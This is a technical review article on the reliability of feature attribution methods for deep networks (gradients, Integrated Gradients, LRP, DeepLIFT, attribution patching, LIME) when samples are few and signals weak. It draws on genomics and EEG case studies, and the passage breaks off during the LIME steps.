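# Reliability of feature attribution for deep networks when samples are few and signals weak

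## What feature attribution is and what it is used for

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a given input by scoring how much each part of that input contributed to it. Formally, an attribution method takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers and returns $d$ scores, $\phi(f,x)$, which divide the credit or blame for the prediction $f(x)$ among those numbers (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

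Each of the $d$ numbers is an input feature, such as a pixel in an image, the voltage at one electrode or the activity of one gene. A deep neural network is a function that passes the features through several layers of simple calculations, which depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs agree with the known answers for a set of examples.

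The weights of a deep network have no individual meaning. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with school grades. A straight-line model that predicts a pupil's mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade has a slope of 0.77, which means that one more point in Portuguese goes with about 0.77 more in mathematics. A three-layer network given all the recorded facts about each pupil predicts much better (its mean squared error is 8.9, against 16.0 for the straight-line model), but none of its weights can be interpreted this way. Attribution is a way round this problem. It is post-hoc, meaning that researchers compute it after training and leave the model unchanged.

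Some users of feature attribution want to inspect the model, for example to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but have little to do with the task. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes such checks on large networks pretrained on gene activity in single cells, with the caveat that lists of known marker genes give only a partial reference. Others want to learn about the world. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging strategy in which scientists collect data about a phenomenon, train a model on the data and explain the model's predictions to get hypotheses about the phenomenon. In genomics, researchers have searched this way for DNA sites linked to age and smoking, and for skin microbes linked to bodily traits. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*,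 each of these searches needed further work to confirm the features it picked out. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) gathered about 409 brain imaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied explanation methods, and found that researchers often chose a method without considering its caveats.

### From tissue samples to a list of genes

Yap, Johnston and colleagues (2021) give a complete example in *Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data*. They trained a network to identify the tissue a sample came from, using the activity of 18,884 genes. Their data were 16,651 samples of 47 kinds of human tissue from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, a public collection. They set aside 50 samples of each tissue for testing and trained the network on the other 14,301, adding synthetic samples of the rarer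 tissues. On the test samples, the network reached an average F1 score of 96.1%. F1 combines the share of a tissue's samples that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that tissue that are correct.

They then computed attributions with SHAP, which a later section explains. For one sample, SHAP gives every gene a score for every tissue, positive if the gene raised the network's probability for that tissue and negative if it lowered it. These scores are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. Listing the important genes for the thyroid requires a global score, which summarises many local ones. The usual global score is the mean of the absolute local scores. Yap and colleagues instead took each gene's median score over the correctly classified samples of a tissue. They kept the 103 genes with the highest medians for each tissue, 2,423 different genes in all. Among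 the genes that appeared only on the thyroid list, they found more genes involved in iodine transport and hormone production than expected by chance, which fits the thyroid's known function.

### Where errors enter

Getting from the samples to a statement such as "these genes mark thyroid tissue" takes four steps: training the network, scoring the features behind single predictions, ranking the features, and interpreting the ranking. Errors can arise at any of these steps or come from the samples themselves. The donors may be unusual, or the laboratory's handling may leave traces in the measurements that happen to correlate with the labels.

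A trained network may have learned something other than the relation that produced the labels, even if, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, its accuracy on the dataset is 100%. Freiesleben and colleagues give a way to measure the resulting error. Let $m$ be the best possible predictor, $\hat m$ the trained network, and $g$ the summary of the model that the researcher wants. The model error is the distance between $g(m)$ and $g(\hat m)$. The estimation error is the distance between $g(\hat m)$ and the value the researcher computes for it from a limited set of cases. In their grades example, most of the uncertainty was model error, and it was widest for pupils with Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17, who were rare. Collecting data on more of these pupils might have reduced it, whereas computing the summary more precisely would have done little.

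Scoring introduces further approximations. An attribution's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the trained model uses, and no post-hoc method guarantees it, as Šarčević and Frid (2026) warn in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They applied five attribution methods to networks that detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain, and compared the methods' rankings of the electrodes using a correlation that equals 1 for identical orders. The correlation was 0.93 between two of the methods, but only 0.36 to 0.44 between a third, DeepSHAP, and each of the other four. Sarpong and Commey cite a broader comparison by Krishna and colleagues, with six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods define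 "contribution" differently, but a reader who sees only one ranking cannot tell how much it depends on the choice of method.

Ranking discards information, because a median can hide a gene that matters a great deal in a few samples, and a mean of absolute values hides the direction of the effect. The cut-off is also a choice, and Yap and colleagues say that no standard rule exists for it. They stopped at 103 because at that depth half of the entries across all tissues were distinct genes.

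A ranking may also lack stability, which is how little an attribution changes when the input, the training data or the random seed (the number that fixes random choices in training, such as the initial weights) changes. Yap and colleagues checked this in one way by running their network on 126 samples from another collection, the Human Protein Atlas, and building new top-103 lists for the 21 tissues it covered. Between 20 and 63 of the 103 genes recurred, with a median of 41. Two random lists would share fewer than one gene on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. Still, more than half of a typical list changed, perhaps in part because the second collection had only three to nine samples per tissue. The check used the same network throughout, so it did not test how retraining would change the list.

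### What the model uses and what is true of the data

A gene's place on the list describes how much the network uses that gene, but in the last step, interpretation, scientists want to draw conclusions about tissue. Freiesleben and colleagues call these two aims model audit and scientific inference, and they think that much of the controversy over explanation methods comes from mixing them up. An auditor checks the model against an existing standard of what is right, while a scientist has no such standard and hopes to learn from the model.

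In the tissue network, a gene that the model relies on can easily be mistaken for a marker of the tissue itself. Staff sampled two brain regions, the cerebellum and the frontal cortex, at autopsy and again later at the biobank. The two rounds count as separate tissue types, and the network rarely confused them, which Yap and colleagues take as a sign that the time of collection affects gene activity. If a gene whose activity drifts after death ranked high for the later cerebellum samples, its score would be faithful because the network does use the gene, but it would be wrong to treat the gene as a marker of the cerebellum.

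Yap and colleagues compared their list of 2,423 genes with a conventional statistical analysis of which genes differ between tissues, and 98.6% of the genes appeared in both. This is good evidence that the genes differ between the tissue groups. However, both analyses used samples from the same source, so the comparison cannot show whether the differences come from biology or from when the samples were collected.

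The score that best describes a model can differ from the one that best describes the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, then scored it anyway with two versions of the same attribution method. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave it a score of zero, which is correct about the model. The version that preserves them gave it a nonzero score, which is reasonable as a description of the data because body mass index is correlated with features that do predict death. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose: a person refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist looking for genes does not care which of several correlated genes one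 model picked. In a test with real gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that preserves correlations recovered more of the 40.

An artefact introduced before training can badly distort a classifier's results. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that machine-learning classifiers could tell cancer types apart by the microbes in tumour samples. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) checked the raw counts in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. For one adrenal cancer, the feature with the highest weight was the virus *Hepandensovirus*, but 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from it and the other had two. The signal came from normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between laboratories, which had given 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours the same distinctive value. Gihawi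 and colleagues then selected microbes with zero reads in every sample they kept, substituted the normalised values and trained classifiers on those alone. The classifiers still reached a median sensitivity of 0.94 and specificity of 0.90.

The high weight on *Hepandensovirus* accurately described the classifier, and it was probably stable too, since the classifier would have relied on the same tag if retrained on the same normalised table. A score can therefore be both faithful and stable without being true of the tissue. More than a dozen later studies had built on the data, and *Nature* has since retracted the paper (Lewandowski, 2026, *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science*). Lewandowski advises treating an attribution as a hypothesis until someone tests it independently. Even a feature that is linked to the outcome need not cause it, and a later section covers features that improve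 a prediction while carrying no information about the target.

### Small samples and weak signals

All of this is harder when the sample is small or the signal is weak. Here, a sample is small when it has few cases relative to the number of features, and a signal is weak when the effects are small relative to the noise. The usual measure of signal strength is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the part of the data that predicts the target relative to the part that does not.

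The simplest statistical model shows that these are separate quantities. Let one feature with standard deviation $s$ predict an outcome with slope $\beta$, plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. An estimate of $\beta$ from $n$ cases has a standard error of about $\sigma/(s\sqrt{n})$, so the effect exceeds its own error by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{n}\times\frac{\beta s}{\sigma}.$$

The left-hand term contains the number of cases, and the right-hand term contains the strength of the signal. Recruiting more patients raises $n$ but does not change $\beta s/\sigma$. A better instrument can reduce $\sigma$ without additional patients. More cases can compensate for a weaker signal, and vice versa, but an effect half as large needs four times as many cases.

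Tissue type is a strong signal that can be learned from a small sample. Yap and colleagues had only 35 samples of kidney cortex to train on, against 18,884 genes, yet kidney cortex is not among the tissues they name as hard to classify. Those are mainly close neighbours, such as adjoining parts of the oesophagus. The signal is so widespread that when they grouped the test samples using random sets of 2,423 genes, the groups matched the true tissues with a score of 0.824 to 0.834, against 0.850 for the top-ranked genes. The mortality model of Chen and colleagues had many samples but a weak signal. With 25,535 people and four features, it ranked a person who died above one who survived only 77% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Some of that shortfall may be due to the linear model, but much of it is presumably because four body and income measurements do not determine who dies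 within five years.

Medical datasets often combine few samples with weak signals. Šarčević and Frid report that many studies of depression from brain recordings rely on private cohorts of 15 to 60 people. Their own study had 140, half of them patients. They cut five minutes of each recording into overlapping two-second segments, each with 19 channels and 400 time points. This gave roughly 200 segments per person, or close to 28,000 training examples, but segments from one person are very similar, so for any claim about depression the sample is still 140 people. The signal is also uncertain, because decades of research have produced no agreed marker of depression in these recordings.

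### How often researchers check

A recent review of breast cancer research suggests that researchers rarely test the scores under such conditions. Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, examined 70 studies that combined at least two kinds of molecular measurement, such as gene activity and DNA methylation. In this field the variables often outnumber the patients by orders of magnitude, and each added kind of measurement leaves fewer patients with complete data. One study had complete data for 104 patients.

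Of the 70 studies, 59 trained a model to predict a known label, and 22 of those used attribution or feature-importance scores, most often SHAP. Only one explicitly tested the stability, fidelity (here, faithfulness) or robustness of its explanations. In 25 studies, researchers checked plausibility by comparing their features with known biological pathways or making a similar comparison, but only two studies examined the selected biology in outside data. These counts include only what the studies reported, so some researchers may have run tests they did not report.

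The labels add another difficulty. In 57 of the studies, the task was to predict a tumour's subtype as defined by PAM50, a test that assigns subtypes from the activity of 50 genes. All 57 gave the model gene activity as input, and none reported removing the 50 genes or their close proxies. An attribution that ranked those genes at the top could be entirely faithful to the model but would mostly show what is already known about how the test works. Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 62 of the 70 used the same cohort, The Cancer Genome Atlas. A gene may recur across ranked lists because the studies share patients.

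## Gradient methods and the assumption that the network is locally linear

Gradient methods score input features using derivatives, which measure how the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each feature. Training software already computes derivatives to adjust the network's weights, and the same software can score every feature with one forward and one backward pass, whereas removing features one at a time takes a separate run for each. However, users usually care about large changes, such as the loss of a whole gene or electrode, and a derivative describes a large change only if the network is approximately linear over that range. This is the assumption of local linearity, and the methods below differ mainly in where they make it.

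### The plain gradient and its error

The plain gradient, which researchers also call saliency, gives feature $i$ the score

$$\phi_i(f,x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

To compute it, a researcher runs the input through the network, chooses an output (usually the score of the predicted class) and applies the chain rule backwards from that output to the input. In the image version that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, each pixel gets the largest absolute derivative among its red, green and blue values. The justification is a first-order Taylor expansion,

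$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,$$

in which each derivative plays the part of a slope in a straight-line model, like the 0.77 for Portuguese grades in the previous section.

The error of this approximation depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient has a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that $\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)\|\le L\|y-x\|$ for any two inputs. The true change in the output is the sum of the slopes along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$:

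$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt.$$

Subtracting the estimate $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ leaves the integral of $(\nabla f(x+t\delta)-\nabla f(x))\cdot\delta$. The point $x+t\delta$ lies at a distance $t\|\delta\|$ from $x$, so this quantity is at most $Lt\|\delta\|^2$. Integrating $t$ from 0 to 1 gives a half, and therefore

$$\left|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\right|\le \frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

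Halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter, and for a linear network $L$ is zero. The training data do not appear in the bound. A small error means the gradient describes the network well near $x$, even if the network has learned noise.

### Linear regions and jumps

Many networks use the ReLU function, $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, each layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore fall into regions, each with its own pattern of active units, and the Taylor approximation is exact within each region.

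At the edge of a region a unit switches, and the gradient can jump. No finite $L$ can bound the rate of change across a jump, so the bound above fails for any step that crosses an edge. A weaker bound still holds, in which the error is at most $\|\delta\|$ times the largest difference between the gradient at $x$ and the gradients along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. This bound shrinks more slowly than the first as the step gets smaller. Every ReLU unit can add edges, so in a large network the region where the gradient describes the network exactly may be tiny compared with any change a scientist cares about.

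Gradient maps of images tend to have high scores scattered over the background. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) review three proposed explanations: the scattered pixels may really matter to the network, the gradient may change abruptly between nearby inputs, or the output may have flattened out near the input so that important features get small derivatives. To test whether the noise can be misleading, they replaced the upper-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, with a patch of random values. The trained network had nonzero gradients on the patch, though its test accuracy barely changed.

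The experiment supports a narrower claim than Kim and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps can be untruthful. The derivatives are correct because the network's output does respond a little to the patch, even though the patch contains no information about the label. The scores therefore describe the network accurately but are misleading about the data. Kim and colleagues' own explanation fits this reading. They propose that networks do not filter out irrelevant features as they pass signals forward from layer to layer.

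### Multiplying by the input

A flattened output causes a different problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The output rises with slope 1 until $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output has risen from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 and $x$ is the only input that could have caused the change. A tissue classifier could behave the same way if a gene's activity had already settled the prediction, so that small changes in that activity had no effect.

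Contribution is a different quantity from responsiveness, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that capital after ten years is $1.05x_1+10x_2$, and that someone invests \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$. The gradient ranks $x_2$ far higher, which is the right advice about where to put the next dollar. But $x_1$ produced \$105,000 of the final capital and $x_2$ only \$10,000. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives these amounts:

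$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that gradient times input is a first-order Taylor attribution with a baseline of zero, where the baseline is the reference input against which the method explains the prediction. The method extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line to an input of zeros. This step is as long as the input itself, so the error can be as large as $L\|x\|^2/2$. In the one-unit example the method gives $2\times 0=0$, so multiplying by the input does not solve the problem of flat outputs.

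### Averaging gradients

SmoothGrad deals with the jumps. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The result approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the network, and the local linearity assumption now applies to that version. The score depends on the amount of noise. In the one-unit example at $x=2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts about 2% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, the average gradient is about 0.16.

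Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages along a line instead. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ and follows the straight line to $x$. Let $\gamma(t)=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way along this line, and let $\partial_i f$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$. The score is

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\partial_i f(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

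In practice the software averages the gradient over $m$ evenly spaced points on the line, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's distance from the baseline. In the example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

The scores also have completeness, meaning they sum to the output at $x$ minus the output at the baseline, which here is $f(2)-f(0)=1$. This provides a check on the arithmetic. With only five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, two of the five gradients are 1 and the score is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Completeness constrains only the total, and with thousands of features there are infinitely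 many ways to divide it. A later section covers a theorem on what complete and linear methods cannot reveal.

With enough points along the path, Integrated Gradients does not need the network to be linear between the baseline and the input, but it does need a choice of baseline and path. In the example, a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 and a baseline of 1 gives 0, and both scores satisfy completeness. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black image as the baseline, black pixels score zero even if the network relies on a dark shape. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image to represent absence, and they advise checking that the network's output for it is near zero. Gene activity data have no obvious equivalent. Zero activity, the average sample and a healthy sample are all possible baselines, and for each one the scores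 explain a different change in the network's output.

The choice of path affects the scores when features work together. Suppose $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values, which the next section explains, give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They also prove that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike, but Sarpong and Commey note that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. One of the required properties, the linearity axiom, says that the scores for a sum of two networks must be the sums of their scores, but it doesn't require the networks themselves to be linear.

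The method can still be useful for finding faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, and noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

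### Passing scores back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT start from the output and share out its score among the units of the layer below, then repeat this for each layer until they reach the input. Let $z_{ij}$ be the signal that unit $i$ sends to unit $j$ (its activation times the connecting weight), $b_j$ the constant that unit $j$ adds, and $r_j$ the score already assigned to unit $j$. In the common version of LRP, the $\epsilon$-rule, unit $i$ receives

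$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}+b_j+\epsilon s_j}\,r_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the sign of the sum before it and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each unit thus gets a share in proportion to the signal it sent. DeepLIFT first runs a baseline input through the network and records the signals $\bar z_{ij}$. It then shares out the change in the output in proportion to the changes in the signals:

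$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}-\bar z_{ij}}{\sum_k (z_{kj}-\bar z_{kj})}\,r_j.$$

Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP and DeepLIFT are both equivalent to backpropagation with one change. At each unit, the methods replace the slope of the activation function with the slope of a straight line. This line ends at the unit's current value and starts at the origin for LRP, or at the unit's value at the baseline for DeepLIFT. Both methods therefore treat the network as linear one unit at a time.

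In the one-unit example, the value entering the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at $x=2$, and the value leaving it goes from 1 to 0. The line between these points has slope ½, so DeepLIFT gives $2\times\tfrac12=1$. LRP gives 0 because the unit is off at $x=2$. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP and DeepLIFT both avoid flat regions, but this is not true of LRP with the $\epsilon$-rule in a ReLU network, where Ancona and colleagues prove that it is the same as gradient times input.

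| Method | Where it assumes a straight line | Score at $x=2$, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Close to the input | 0 |
| Gradient times input | From the input to zero | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | Close to the input, after blurring | about 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | Only between neighbouring points on the path | 1 |
| LRP, $\epsilon$-rule | At each unit, from the origin | 0 |
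| DeepLIFT | At each unit, from its baseline value | 1 |

The straight lines cause problems in several settings. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so the line from the origin has a slope of about 50 for a unit with an input of 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP on networks with sigmoid units concentrated the scores on a few features and gave no meaningful results. The choice of $\epsilon$ is also somewhat arbitrary and matters most when the denominator is small. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends computing the rule as gradient times input, which needs no division.

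DeepLIFT can give scores that don't add up to the change in output when a network multiplies signals together, as some networks for text do. For example, when the input to $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)\times\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ changes from a baseline of zeros to $(2,1)$, the output changes by 1, but DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

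Scores from LRP and DeepLIFT can also depend on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks with the same output for every input, and each method scored the features differently in the two networks. Integrated Gradients gives such networks the same scores because it uses only the gradients of the function. This matters to scientists because two training runs could produce the same function with different weights.

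### Why agreement between methods can mislead

For a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere. Gradient times input therefore gives $w_ix_i$, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because the gradient it averages is constant. DeepLIFT and LRP also give $w_ix_i$ because their linear approximations are exact for this model, and setting the feature to zero lowers the output by the same amount. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give $w_i$, so they can rank the features differently from the other methods. In a survey of the theory, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Deng, Pei and colleagues show that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply an average gradient by a distance from a baseline. The two methods differ only in the baseline and in where they take the average.

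Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and found that all the attribution methods that multiply by the input gave equivalent scores. The network was behaving almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context.

Near-linearity alone can make attribution methods agree, even when the model is poor. The methods would agree perfectly on a linear model fitted to pure noise, but the resulting feature ranking would be useless for describing the data.

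In *E-MDD*, a recent study of depression, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat agreement between attribution methods as a sign of reliability. They used electrical brain recordings from 58 people. A large pretrained network, whose weights they left unchanged, turned each four-second segment into 512 numbers. They combined these with 20 conventional measurements and trained a small classifier with two hidden layers to separate patients from healthy people. Then they ranked the 512 numbers with Integrated Gradients, with occlusion (removing one feature at a time) and with DeepSHAP, which passes scores back much as DeepLIFT does. The rank correlations between pairs of methods were 0.948, 0.950 and 0.985, and any two methods shared 17 to 19 of their top 20 features. They conclude that the features the model relies on are stable and reproducible.

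The correlations show that the ranking hardly depends on which of the three methods the researcher picks. This is useful to know because DeepSHAP agreed only weakly with the other methods in Šarčević and Frid's study of depression. The three methods may agree here because the small classifier is nearly linear in the 512 numbers, because they are too closely related to disagree much, or because averaging over many segments removed the differences. Comparing the gradients at different people's recordings would help test the first explanation, since they would hardly vary if the classifier were nearly linear.

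All three methods scored the same trained classifier, so their agreement is no evidence that another training run or another group of patients would give the same ranking. The classifier's performance is also quite uncertain. On the 17 people kept for testing, the probability that it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.00. In addition, the methods scored only the 512 numbers, not the electrodes.

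### Small changes in the input

If the gradient changes quickly between nearby inputs, two almost identical inputs can get very different scores. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have searched for such pairs with attacks that make a small change to an image, leaving the predicted class the same but greatly altering the attribution.

The constant $L$ from the Taylor bound reappears here. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) analyse a one-layer network $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$ with a smooth activation function $H$. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the plain gradient changes by at most

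$$\sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|.$$

The factor in front of the distance is the Lipschitz constant of this network's gradient. Strong curvature and large weights therefore make the scores less stable and less accurate over a distance. The corresponding bound for Integrated Gradients has an extra term that depends on the slope of $H$. That term remains even for a linear network, because the score $w_ix_i$ changes with $x_i$.

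Because the curvature is a property of the network, Bhusal and colleagues tried to improve the scores by changing how the network is trained. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging small distortion of each example, and the network trains on the distorted versions so that it learns to give the same answer for similar inputs. On three image collections, this concentrated the scores on fewer pixels and made the maps more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images. But it worsened another measure of stability, which compares the change in the scores with the change in the network's outputs. For the plain gradient on FMNIST, a set of clothing images, this measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12 (lower is better). The increases on the other two collections were smaller.

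To counter this, Bhusal and colleagues added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps near the input. This lowered the measure to 11.77 on the clothing images, still above its value after ordinary training. They also asked 65 graduate students which maps were easiest to understand, and 58% chose those from the network with the blurring block, 27% those from plain adversarial training and 15% those from ordinary training. This preference is evidence that the maps are clear, but a clear map can still misrepresent the network.

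Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on the clothing images, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. Adding the blur made almost no difference on the first two and reduced the third further, to 66.6%. The steadier maps therefore describe a different, less accurate network. When the signal is weak, the original network may be only slightly better than guessing, and a loss of ten percentage points could remove whatever the researcher hoped to explain.

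Kiourti and colleagues question what stability tests measure, because two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. For one image, adding random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel changed the predicted class in about half of the copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 changed it in 85%. If the attribution scores also change, the cause may be the network rather than the attribution method, and a faithful method should reflect the change.

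They propose comparing scores only between inputs that are close together and get nearly the same output for the predicted class. They train a separate network to generate such inputs. To test the idea, they trained a good and a deliberately poor network on each of three image collections. An existing stability measure, which compares the scores of neighbouring examples in the same class, ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients came last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

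This is decent evidence that the older measure mixes the quality of the network with that of the method, but weaker evidence that the new measure isolates the method. The new measure is a distance between raw scores, so a method could do well just because its scores are small. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method that gave the same map for every input would be perfectly stable. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness on a test that removes features, while the less stable Integrated Gradients did better on that test. For someone interpreting a single patient's scores, an unstable ranking is a problem whether the network or the method causes it.

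### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models now use the first-order approximation on a large scale, applied to the model's internal components. In activation patching, they run the model on two contrasting prompts, copy the activation of one component from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly but needs a new run for every component. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a single backward pass. If $M$ is the output of interest, $a$ the component's activation and $\delta$ the difference between its activations on the two prompts, the estimate is

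$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

This has the same form as gradient times input, with the activation from the other prompt as the baseline. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies the method to reasoning models. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses a similar approximation to screen all of a model's neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text).

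Researchers can measure the error of the linear assumption directly here because the exact effects are available. Zhang and Wang (2026) did so for 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15% to 22% on tasks where the model had to work out which person a sentence refers to, and 42% to 69% on tasks that required recalling a fact. In the small language model GPT-2, the estimate for one attention head was 4.4 times too low. The head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 by estimated effect would have missed it.

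The leading error term is the curvature that the Taylor expansion leaves out, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature arises in the layers after the component. The curvature from those layers was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so inspecting a component alone reveals little about whether its score is reliable.

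Computing the missing term takes one extra backward pass and often reduces the error substantially, in the easiest case from 7.4% to 0.6%. But in one model the step was too long for the expansion to work, and the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the step into five lowered it to 18%. On fact recall, even the five-step version left errors of 32% to 64%, so these models can be far from linear over a realistic change.

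Attribution patching can also be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares its estimates with the exact effects of patching in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any type tested, but their exact effect was negative.

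Averaging local estimates into a global score does not necessarily remove such errors, however many examples are included. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors of different components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, and that each component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors recur, they can be partly corrected. Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects on a few prompts and added each component's typical error to its estimates, which cut the error of the average effects on fact recall by 75% to 79%.

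## LIME and Shapley values and the assumption that effects add up

Gradient methods need access to the inside of a network. LIME and Shapley values need only its outputs: they change or remove several features at once, run the network again and summarise the results as one number per feature. In the common notation of Sarpong and Commey, both explain a prediction with a sum,

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i,$$

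where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum describes the network exactly only under additivity, meaning that the effect of each feature does not depend on the others. Additivity is a weaker assumption than linearity. The function $x_1^2+\sin x_2$ is additive but not linear, and $x_1x_2$ is neither. When a network is not additive, the methods still return a score for each feature, but the scores depend on how each method averages over the combinations it tries.

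### LIME step by step

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain one prediction of any classifier:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
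3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy $z$ a weight $\pi(z)$ that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ that minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, usually with a limit on how many parts it may use.
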